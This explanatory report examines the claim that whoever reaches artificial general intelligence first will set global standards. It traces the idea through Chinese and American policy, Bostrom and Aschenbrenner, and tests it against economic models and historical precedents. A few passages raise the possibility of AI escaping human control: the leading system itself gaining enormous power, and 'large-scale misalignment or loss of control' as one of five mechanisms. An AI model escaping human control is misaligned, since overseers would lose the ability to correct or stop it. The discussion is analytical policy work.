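# The race to artificial general intelligence and the claim that the winner sets the standard

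## What does it mean to say that the first to reach AGI sets the standard?

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition to build AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The main rivals are the United States and China, and within each country a handful of companies. Officials and executives, especially in the United States, often claim that whoever reaches AGI first will set the standard, meaning that everyone else will have to accept the winner's technology, rules or values. American officials have used this claim to argue for more data centres and tighter limits on what China can buy, and against heavy regulation at home.

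The slogan is hard to test because "first" could refer to a single invention or a share of the world market, and "standard" could mean anything from a file format to a political system.

### Terms and competitors

AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. There is no agreed test for it, so informed people can look at the same system and disagree about whether the race is already over. Superintelligence is a more advanced stage, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some who expect it think it could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that are good at AI research would help build better ones, which would speed up the research again. This self-reinforcing process is usually called an intelligence explosion.

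A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, under a June 2026 US order the National Security Agency is to test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which count as frontier models.

Models are one layer of the AI stack, which also includes the chips, data centres, software and applications that an AI service needs. A country can lead in one layer and trail in another. In the summary of its July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House claims that America leads in data-centre construction, chip performance and models, but concedes that growth in American energy capacity stalled in the 1970s while China has been expanding its grid fast.

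The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Nvidia's chips power much of the industry. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the best-known Chinese developers. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer controls. Many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. In September 2026, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described such models as nearly as powerful as their American counterparts, at a fraction of the cost.

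### The American renaming of AI

The term "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had still used the old name in June, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

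The official reason, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they coined the older term. The newspaper's own explanation is public opinion, and it cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

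The order uses "super intelligence" as a new name for what federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans have set, which includes spam filters and software that recommends films. Congress passed it as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

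The meaning could still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to write a draft definition for Congress, which may widen or replace the old one. Until the definition changes, "super intelligence" in an American document of late 2026 means AI in general.

This matters for reading the news. On the day of the order, technology executives also signed what Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, called an "SI accord". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new US–China dialogue on "superintelligence". The agenda in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers how to test advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and alert each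 other to serious incidents. A literal reader would instead think the two governments were discussing machines that outclass every human.

### The claim as officials make it

The best-known official version of this claim opens the US government's web page for the *AI Action Plan*. The White House writes that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards", and that economic and security benefits will follow.

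Bessent, a leading figure in Washington's AI policy, stated the idea more forcefully in April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, to a public forum on the existential risks of AI. In a post on X, which Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback* quotes at length, Bessent objected that Sanders was asking foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI. He argued, in a passage carried by Responsible Statecraft, that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Sanders answered, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too.

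In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he told an audience in Washington that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

### Three meanings of "standard"

Engineers use "standard" to mean a technical specification that a recognised body such as ISO, IEC or the ITU has formally adopted. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which lists requirements for how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. National delegations negotiate such standards in committee. This one was adopted without any country winning a race to AGI, though a country with strong companies can send more experts and better proposals.

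A market standard is a technology that becomes the common one because most people use it, without needing approval from a standards body such as ISO. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (ETO AGORA, 2025) uses the word in this sense when it says that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and it gives this as the reason they have geostrategic value. For example, if enough universities build their tools on one free model, that model becomes the standard among them.

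The standard can also mean political rules and values, such as what an AI system may do, which questions it refuses, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Bessent used this sense in May 2026, when he told CNBC that the government would put "US best practices, US values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). His April post also fits this sense, since the quarrel with Sanders was about regulation.

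All of these meanings appear in the Action Plan. The White House wants to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, spread American systems and hardware abroad, and make sure that frontier AI protects "Free Speech and American Values". Whether the sentence about the largest ecosystem is true depends on which meaning the reader has in mind. If it is about market standards, it is nearly true by definition, because the largest ecosystem is the one that most people use. If it is about formal standards, it is a prediction about how committees behave. The claim is most ambitious if it is about rules and values, because a government can use American chips and models and still pass its own laws on what those models may do.

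### First to AGI, or largest ecosystem

The first-to-AGI claim is that the first country to build AGI gains enough power to set the terms for the rest. The largest-ecosystem claim is that the country whose AI technology is most widely used sets the standards, whoever reaches AGI first. People often read the Action Plan as making the first-to-AGI claim, because its language of racing and dominance suggests a finishing line and the White House writes that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

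But the plan's sentence about standards concerns size, and the White House's summary of the plan never mentions AGI. The plan calls for the United States to have the most powerful systems, then immediately calls for it to lead in applying them, because "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". Its section on diplomacy calls for worldwide adoption of American systems, hardware and standards. This is a programme for diffusion, the spread of a technology through economies and across borders, and it would make sense even if AGI never arrived.

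Bessent's September warning is closer to the first-to-AGI claim. He said that if China were "to pull away from us on AI", nothing else would matter, including the American defence budget. But he was talking about AI as a whole and named no threshold.

A country could win the race to AGI and still lose the ecosystem. Suppose an American company builds AGI and charges a high price for access, while Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for most offices. Something like this is already beginning. SiliconANGLE reports that Chinese models are gaining ground with American businesses, which find them more than capable enough and far cheaper. How much that matters depends on lock-in, which occurs when users stay with a technology because the trouble and expense of switching outweigh the benefits of a better alternative. Where switching is easy, a company can lose even a large user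 base.

The two claims also support different policies. A government that believes the first-to-AGI claim should keep its best chips away from its rival, which is the purpose of export controls, the legal limits on selling such technology abroad. A government that believes the largest-ecosystem claim has a reason to sell, since every customer abroad becomes a user of the American stack. In May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Such sales both extend the American ecosystem and equip a competitor in the race to AGI, so whether approving them was a mistake depends largely on which claim is true.

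### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the first-to-AGI argument runs like this:

1. There is a threshold, AGI or something past it, beyond which AI gives a country far more than the systems just below it did.
2. One country will cross that threshold clearly before its rivals.
3. Its lead will last.
4. It can turn the lead into economic and military power over others.
5. It can turn that power into standards that other countries have to accept.
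6. The rival, had it won, would have set worse ones.

The argument needs all six premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones above it, would give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall. Even so, a one-in-four chance of domination by a rival would worry any government. The largest-ecosystem claim requires only a broad user base that is unlikely to switch and some way of turning use into standards, with no need for a threshold or a clear first arrival.

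The premise that there is a threshold is the hardest to check in advance. If each new AI model is somewhat more useful than the last, there may be no moment when anyone wins. Even if there were, governments might not recognise it without an agreed test for AGI.

As for a clear first arrival, Bessent himself put the American lead over China at three to six months in April 2026, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. A gap that small could still be decisive if an intelligence explosion began at the threshold, because the leader would then pull further ahead every week. But if progress beyond the threshold is slow, the rival arrives half a year later and the leader has gained very little by being first. The second and third premises therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research.

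The best reason to expect a lasting lead is computing power, which takes money, chips and electricity to match. The Miami Herald reported that Bessent has pointed to America's advantage in computing power. But in September 2026 the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American frontier models. If rivals can learn that much by querying a model, a lead in models will last only if the leader can prevent the extraction or keep its best systems out of reach.

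The strongest version of the fourth premise is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. A weaker version is that the winner gains only a richer economy and a better army. This is much easier to believe, but it gives less support to the next premise, because rich and well-armed countries often fail to impose their rules on others.

That fifth premise also assumes that one nation will set the standard for everybody. In his April post, Bessent takes it for granted that if America does not, some other nation will. Yet countries could negotiate a common standard or live with several. Xue Lan, one of the scientists Bessent objected to, said at the forum that the story of a US–China race is "inaccurate". In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he describes a global race to develop the best model that is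 also safe and reliable. He grants that the geopolitical rivalry is real and asks for "safe zones" within it, where the two countries could work together on AI safety.

The last premise is a value judgment, and many people in democracies will find it the easiest of the six to accept. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and few people outside China would choose that as a global default. But the premise is a comparison that has to hold for the particular standards at stake. A Chinese proposal on how to report AI accidents, for example, might be perfectly good.

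The argument also assumes that the winner controls what it has built, which the list leaves out. Sanders had called his forum to question this assumption. If American engineers built an AGI and could not control it, the fourth premise would fail for the United States just as it would for China, and so would every claim that depends on it.

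## Where did the idea of a race to AGI come from?

The first-to-AGI argument developed over about seven years. In 2017 Americans worried that China would overtake the United States in a broad field of technology. Writers on superintelligence supplied the idea that a single threshold decides the contest, and that idea became popular in Washington only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

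### A plan and a remark

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants to build China's "first-mover advantage". It also observes that developed countries are competing over standards and regulations as well as talent and core technology. A Chinese government document therefore used much of the vocabulary of the race from the start.

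The goals are those of an industrial policy, though. By 2030 China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and AI widely used in production, social governance and national defence. None of these targets involves building a machine that would end the contest. The State Council also admits that China trails developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

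Many American readers took this as a challenge, though they could have read it as a programme for catching up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

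Six weeks after the plan came out, Vladimir Putin said of AI in a talk marking the start of the Russian school year, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the remark and credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also reports less famous parts of the talk, in which Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the whole world if it took the lead.

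Putin went beyond prosperity and security to say that the leader in AI would rule the world, but he did not explain why leading would bring so much power. Meyer offered a reason by linking the remark to a fear shared by Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AI might become superintelligent so quickly that competing projects could not catch up. Whoever had built the leading system, or the system itself, would then have enormous power.

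### A contest over rules

By 2019 the two governments were also competing over standards. According to Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules*, China published a report on ethical norms and technical standards in 2018, which called standards key to "seizing a new round of technology dominance". A few months later it hosted the first major international meeting on AI standards, where its delegates got good positions on the planning groups. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a plan for measuring the accuracy, trustworthiness and bias of AI systems.

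The prize included royalties, which a company can collect when its patented technology becomes part of a standard, as Qualcomm does in wireless. It also included influence over what words like "fairness" would mean in practice. The rivalry became linked to standards at this point, but committees set those standards. Elham Tabassi of NIST expected a compromise and told Axios, "One country is not getting exactly what it wants."

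The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, turned the worry into policy proposals. In its 2021 report, it warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer's summary of the report, the commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. These measures made sense as a response to a strong competitor, whether or not AGI was involved.

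### How superintelligence reached Washington

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how quickly machines might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If this takeoff were fast enough, a project slightly ahead of the others might complete it before they had properly begun, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner could be a country, a company, or any other group that controlled the leading system.

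According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent (short timelines), that AI would then improve very quickly (fast takeoff), and that the leader would gain power over other countries (decisive strategic advantage). The case for a race depends on all three. A fast takeoff expected in 2090 would not worry officials now in office, and if a takeoff gave no power over other countries, the loser would be behind but safe. Combined with the existing rivalry with China, the three ideas lead to the conclusion that the United States must reach AGI first and hold China back.

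The ideas spread partly through people who moved from research into government. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, before he worked at Schmidt's commission. He later served in the White House science office, and WIRED counted him among those behind the export controls of October 2022. Those controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so official interest in the subject predates the chatbot, which brought a view already held by a small circle to a much larger audience. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to the subject of China.

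Transformer's article on this history is critical. Its author was also co-writing a paper on how the industry has used the China story, and discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the think tanks involved. The article gives better evidence of who met than of whether anyone was persuaded. Even a complete record of the lobbying would not settle whether the argument is sound.

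### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays from June 2024. OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, and he thought AGI was plausible by 2027 if computing power and algorithms kept improving at that pace. He argued that companies could then use vast numbers of AI systems as AI researchers to fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less, and that this would produce superintelligence.

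The argument then became military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as writing that superintelligence would give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who had it would "wield complete dominance" over those who did not. He thought even a country slightly behind would be at the leader's mercy. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize AGI's importance, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He proposed measures including a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy.

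Aschenbrenner added a date and a chain of causes from the automation of AI research to the defeat of a nuclear-armed state. Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions this chain depends on. The leap in military capability must be very sudden, because rivals could roughly keep up with a gradual one. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its opponent's cities has not been fully dominated. Finally, rivals must fail to stop the project before it is finished. This last condition is a problem for the argument, because if China recognized the importance of AGI as Aschenbrenner predicted, it would have every reason to try to stop the project.

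The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading the technology through its economy, even if it didn't lead in developing it. Applying Aschenbrenner's conclusion to a "race to AGI" assumes that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI.

Shortly after publishing, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is probably both a conflict of interest and a sign that he believes what he wrote.

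### The Manhattan Project recommendation

Five months later, the argument appeared in an official document, the annual report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published on 19 November 2024. Congress created USCC in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

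The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders American suppliers must fill first. The commissioners unanimously approved the report, which had 32 recommendations, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

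The commission's definition of AGI combines two different goals. In the same sentence, it describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description fits AGI, but the second comes close to superintelligence, so a programme manager could not tell from the definition when the goal had been met.

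The commission also gave little justification for its proposal. Anna Tong of Reuters reported that it gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told her that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. His argument is a reason to put new technology to use quickly, and it supports the largest-ecosystem claim at least as well as it supports a crash programme to invent AGI.

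Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, argued more from caution. In an interview with Axios (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and said the United States should not wait for its spies to report that China was ahead. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he answered that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer did not address the possibility that nobody would be able to control it.

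The proposal seems to have made no progress, at least in public. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman wrote that it had not yet significantly influenced American policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report while Congress was busy with a budget bill.

The public part of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not include the AGI programme. Its new goal with a deadline is "Quantum First" by 2030. One item, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the programme may still be recommended there. Kuiken was vice chair by the time of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has a chapter on China's bid to control the AI stack, from chips to models.

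### The bomb and the Moon

Kuiken compared his programme with the Manhattan Project and Apollo because the government had carried out both through contracts with industry. He is right about the contracts, since DuPont built reactors for the bomb project and Grumman built the lunar lander. But the government was the only customer for either product, whereas AI companies sell their models to a wide range of customers, including schoolchildren and foreign ministries.

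Both projects also had a clear finish line. The Trinity test in July 1945 would show whether the bomb worked. President Kennedy defined success in space as landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the 1960s, and hundreds of millions of people watched the landing on television. AGI has no comparable finish line, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a few researchers already believe it has arrived. They add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Governments may therefore keep racing after they have won, or panic over a rival that is well behind.

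The atomic bomb is the better comparison for the stakes, since a single invention did transform the balance of power, but it is a poor precedent for the winner setting the terms. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin, even though they did not yet have a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which contains the main rules on nuclear weapons that most of the world eventually accepted, long after both had armed.

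The Manhattan Project also began as a race against Nazi Germany. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the project continued. Kuiken's advice to assume the worst about a rival would have been sensible in 1942, when the Americans knew little about German progress, but wrong two years later. Anyone who follows that advice needs a way to tell when the rival isn't racing.

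The Moon landing gives the slogan even less support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before Apollo 11 landed. The treaty forbids any country to claim the Moon as its territory. The competitors therefore agreed on the most important rule during the race, and landing first brought the United States prestige but no claim to territory.

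People who expect an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that bombs and rockets could not design their own successors, so a lead in either did not make the leader progress faster. If AGI could design its successor, a lead of a few months might be worth more than four years of nuclear monopoly. But this reply depends on a forecast about AI research, and if AGI is that different from earlier technologies, their history loses most of its value as evidence for the argument.

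### One Chinese model, several lessons

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies".

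The USCC's commissioners drew other lessons. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tightening export controls. Kuiken saw the model as the sort of surprise he had warned about, and as a reason to move ahead with the AGI project. People thus used the same model to argue for freeing American companies from rules, for stricter rules on what they could sell to China, and for a large government programme.

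On all of these readings, a close rival is a reason to hurry, but it is also evidence against a lasting victory. If Chinese companies can repeatedly come near the frontier soon after American ones reach it, each American lead is worth less. Unless takeoff is fast, racing harder would then mostly produce another short lead.

### A president and his advisers

The Trump administration inherited the idea of a race but did not agree on what winning meant. By the spring of 2026 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is the largest-ecosystem claim. As Transformer observes, it weakens the case for cutting off China's supply of chips.

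In September 2026, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else (quoted from The New York Times by Rendall and colleagues). Putin had said something similar nine years earlier, and both statements are vague about what winning would mean. Krishnan could accept Trump's statement if winning meant having the most users, while Aschenbrenner could accept it if winning meant reaching superintelligence first.

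On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By then the White House was calling all AI "super intelligence", so we can infer very little from the name about whether the believers in a threshold had won the internal argument, or which race the president thinks he is in.

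## Would the first country to build AGI gain a lasting advantage?

The first country to build AGI would almost certainly gain something from it, but people disagree about how much and for how long. The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that there is only a race if the prize is of this kind. Countries are not in a "GDP race", because economic growth has no finishing line and a country with a smaller economy can keep growing. If AGI brought wealth and better weapons but no control over other countries, the losers would remain independent, and together they might hold out until they caught up.

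To dominate, the first country to build AGI would have to widen its lead through faster AI research, then turn that lead into economic, cyber or military power before its rivals caught up.

### AI that does AI research

Improving an AI model involves having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Thousands of copies of an AGI could do all the thinking this requires around the clock, which might lead to an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that the process could extend beyond software, because AI might also design better chips and help factories make more of them. A state would have particular reason to want this, because a lead in software is much less useful without the chips to run it on.

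No one has observed the effects of AGI, but many researchers expect it to speed up technological progress greatly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

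As of 2026, nobody has yet shown a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research as a whole. But Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a 2026 test of whether agents can take over post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one.

AI could write most of the code without having that effect, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a research project's time. AI that made coding ten times faster would shorten the project by 36 per cent, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would less than double the speed. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. An AGI could help with the decisions, but the experiments would still occupy scarce chips for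 hours or weeks. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI that works quickly and also learns far more from each experiment.

### Six months ahead, at ten times the speed

A hypothetical example shows how a large speed-up would affect a small lead. Country A is six months ahead of country B. Reaching AGI makes each country's progress ten times faster, and nothing else changes. The table measures progress in months at the pre-AGI pace, with AGI at zero.

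| Months since A reached AGI | A's level | B's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

During the first six months, A gains 60 months of progress. Then B reaches AGI and speeds up too, so the gap in progress stops growing at 60 months. B is still six months behind on the calendar, since it reaches A's month 6 level at month 12.

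People who call a six-month lead trivial and people who say it could be overwhelming may therefore be describing the same race. B will have everything A has now in half a year, but at any given moment A is ahead by the equivalent of five years of research, about the gap between GPT-3 in 2020 and the leading models of 2025.

The value of A's advantage depends on what A can do before B also has AGI. If A could shut down B's AI project within a month, B would never reach AGI. If A's best idea is a weapon that takes three years to build, B will have the same design long before A's first one is finished. A would then have the weapon six months before B, the same lead it would have had without AGI.

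The result depends on the example's assumptions. If progress stalls at level 60 because the remaining problems are too hard, B catches up at month 12. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, as in a true intelligence explosion, the gap keeps widening even after B has AGI. The size of the original lead also matters. An April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China at two to three months, which would become a gap of 20 to 30 months in this example.

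### Five ways to gain or lose power

A country with a 60-month lead in AI has better AI. It still has to do something with it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report that Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
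- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects.

Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes his method as "informed speculation". He argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. It would have to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he thinks turning AGI into dominance could sometimes be unworkable.

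However capable an AGI is, it adds to economic output only if it costs less to run than the engineer it replaces. Its owner also needs enough chips and electricity to run millions of copies, and enough customers for what they produce.

Influence over information is harder to turn into obedience. A country that supplies the systems through which foreigners search, read and write could favour its own view of the world. CNAS recommends that the United States offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and leaves other countries free to make their own choices, which suggests that this influence is limited because customers can go elsewhere. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon calls it fanciful that AGI could quickly get huge majorities to believe whatever its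 owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, as social media has done. That could weaken a rival without making its citizens loyal to the winner.

New military capabilities could come from better weapons or better decisions. Staff at OpenAI stress better decisions in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which lists states' ability to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment among the main things AI will alter, alongside military force and the resources behind national power. But superior intelligence has limits against people who know they are facing it. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that adversaries in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. Fearon gives the simplest case, a general who chooses between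 lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. The toss could in principle be predicted from physics, but the enemy's AGI would lack the detailed information to do so.

The last two mechanisms could leave the winner weaker than before. A country that lost control of its AGI would gain nothing from building it first. One that kept control could still suffer politically if AGI put large numbers of its citizens out of work. CNAS wants programmes to cushion these effects and preserve social cohesion. The Cipher Brief article calls the displacement of workers a "sizable blind spot" in Washington's strategy. The country that automates first will probably face this problem first, without another country's experience to learn from.

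### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The case for dominance is most persuasive when the five mechanisms work together, with growth funding the rest. Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI systems have solved robotics, machines can do physical as well as mental work, and robot factories can build more robot factories. He thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than its rivals' within a decade. The leader could then win by sheer quantity, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He acknowledges that many frictions could slow this, but says a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike" inventions.

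Steady growth, even when very fast, does not turn a short lead into dominance. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. But if the second also starts growing at 30 per cent after six months, the first ends up only about 12 per cent larger.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers what happens if growth after AGI is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. For example, the leader's economy might double in twelve months, again in six and again in three, while a rival of the same initial size follows the same path six months later. The leader would be 1.4 times as large as its rival after its first doubling, twice as large after the second and 2.8 times as large after the third. The ratio keeps rising even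 though the rival repeats the leader's growth exactly.

On this account, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by coming to own most of the world economy, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. This makes Forethought's argument harder to dismiss than a story about a surprise attack, because it doesn't depend on a plan for conquest or an unusually aggressive leader.

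The argument depends on growth accelerating for long enough. Economies need land, energy and materials, so their doubling times cannot keep shrinking forever, and once growth becomes steady the leader's share stops rising. If growth then slows, the rival begins to catch up. Forethought also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. That is reasonable for isolating the economics, but a country that could see itself shrinking to a tiny share of the world economy would have a strong reason to act early.

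In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 RAND study, Tobias Sytsma models two competing economies to examine when a lead grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and brings in money for more hardware. Two things work against this cycle: technology spreads to the follower, and the leader cannot expand its stock of capital immediately.

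Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions. He found two broad outcomes. In one, the forces that help the follower are stronger, and the economies converge. In the other, the feedback is strong enough for even a modest early lead to grow into extreme economic dominance. His model suggests that an intelligence explosion would be enough to produce dominance but is not necessary, since wide use and reinvested profits can also produce it more slowly.

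Dominance that builds up slowly through use and investment fits the largest-ecosystem claim better than the first-to-AGI claim. A country that arrived second but used AI far more widely could build the stronger feedback loop. In Sytsma's simulations, followers gain most by acting while the gap is small. They can delay or prevent this slow kind of dominance, but they can do little about an intelligence explosion once it is under way.

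Sytsma's model makes some generous assumptions about AGI, including that it substitutes perfectly for human labour, works reliably and stays under control. The results show that lasting dominance is economically coherent, but its likelihood depends on feedback strengths that no one has been able to measure in an economy with AGI.

### Stolen weights and fast imitation

All these calculations assume that the follower has to do its own research, but it might be able to copy the leader's model instead. Anyone with suitable chips and a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without paying to develop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help.

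Suppose that B steals A's latest model at month 3 of the invented race. B jumps from −3 to 30, closing a 33-month gap in the time it takes to transfer a file. Rendall, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage from AGI short-lived. CNAS seems to agree that theft could work, at least for the United States, which it advises to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first.

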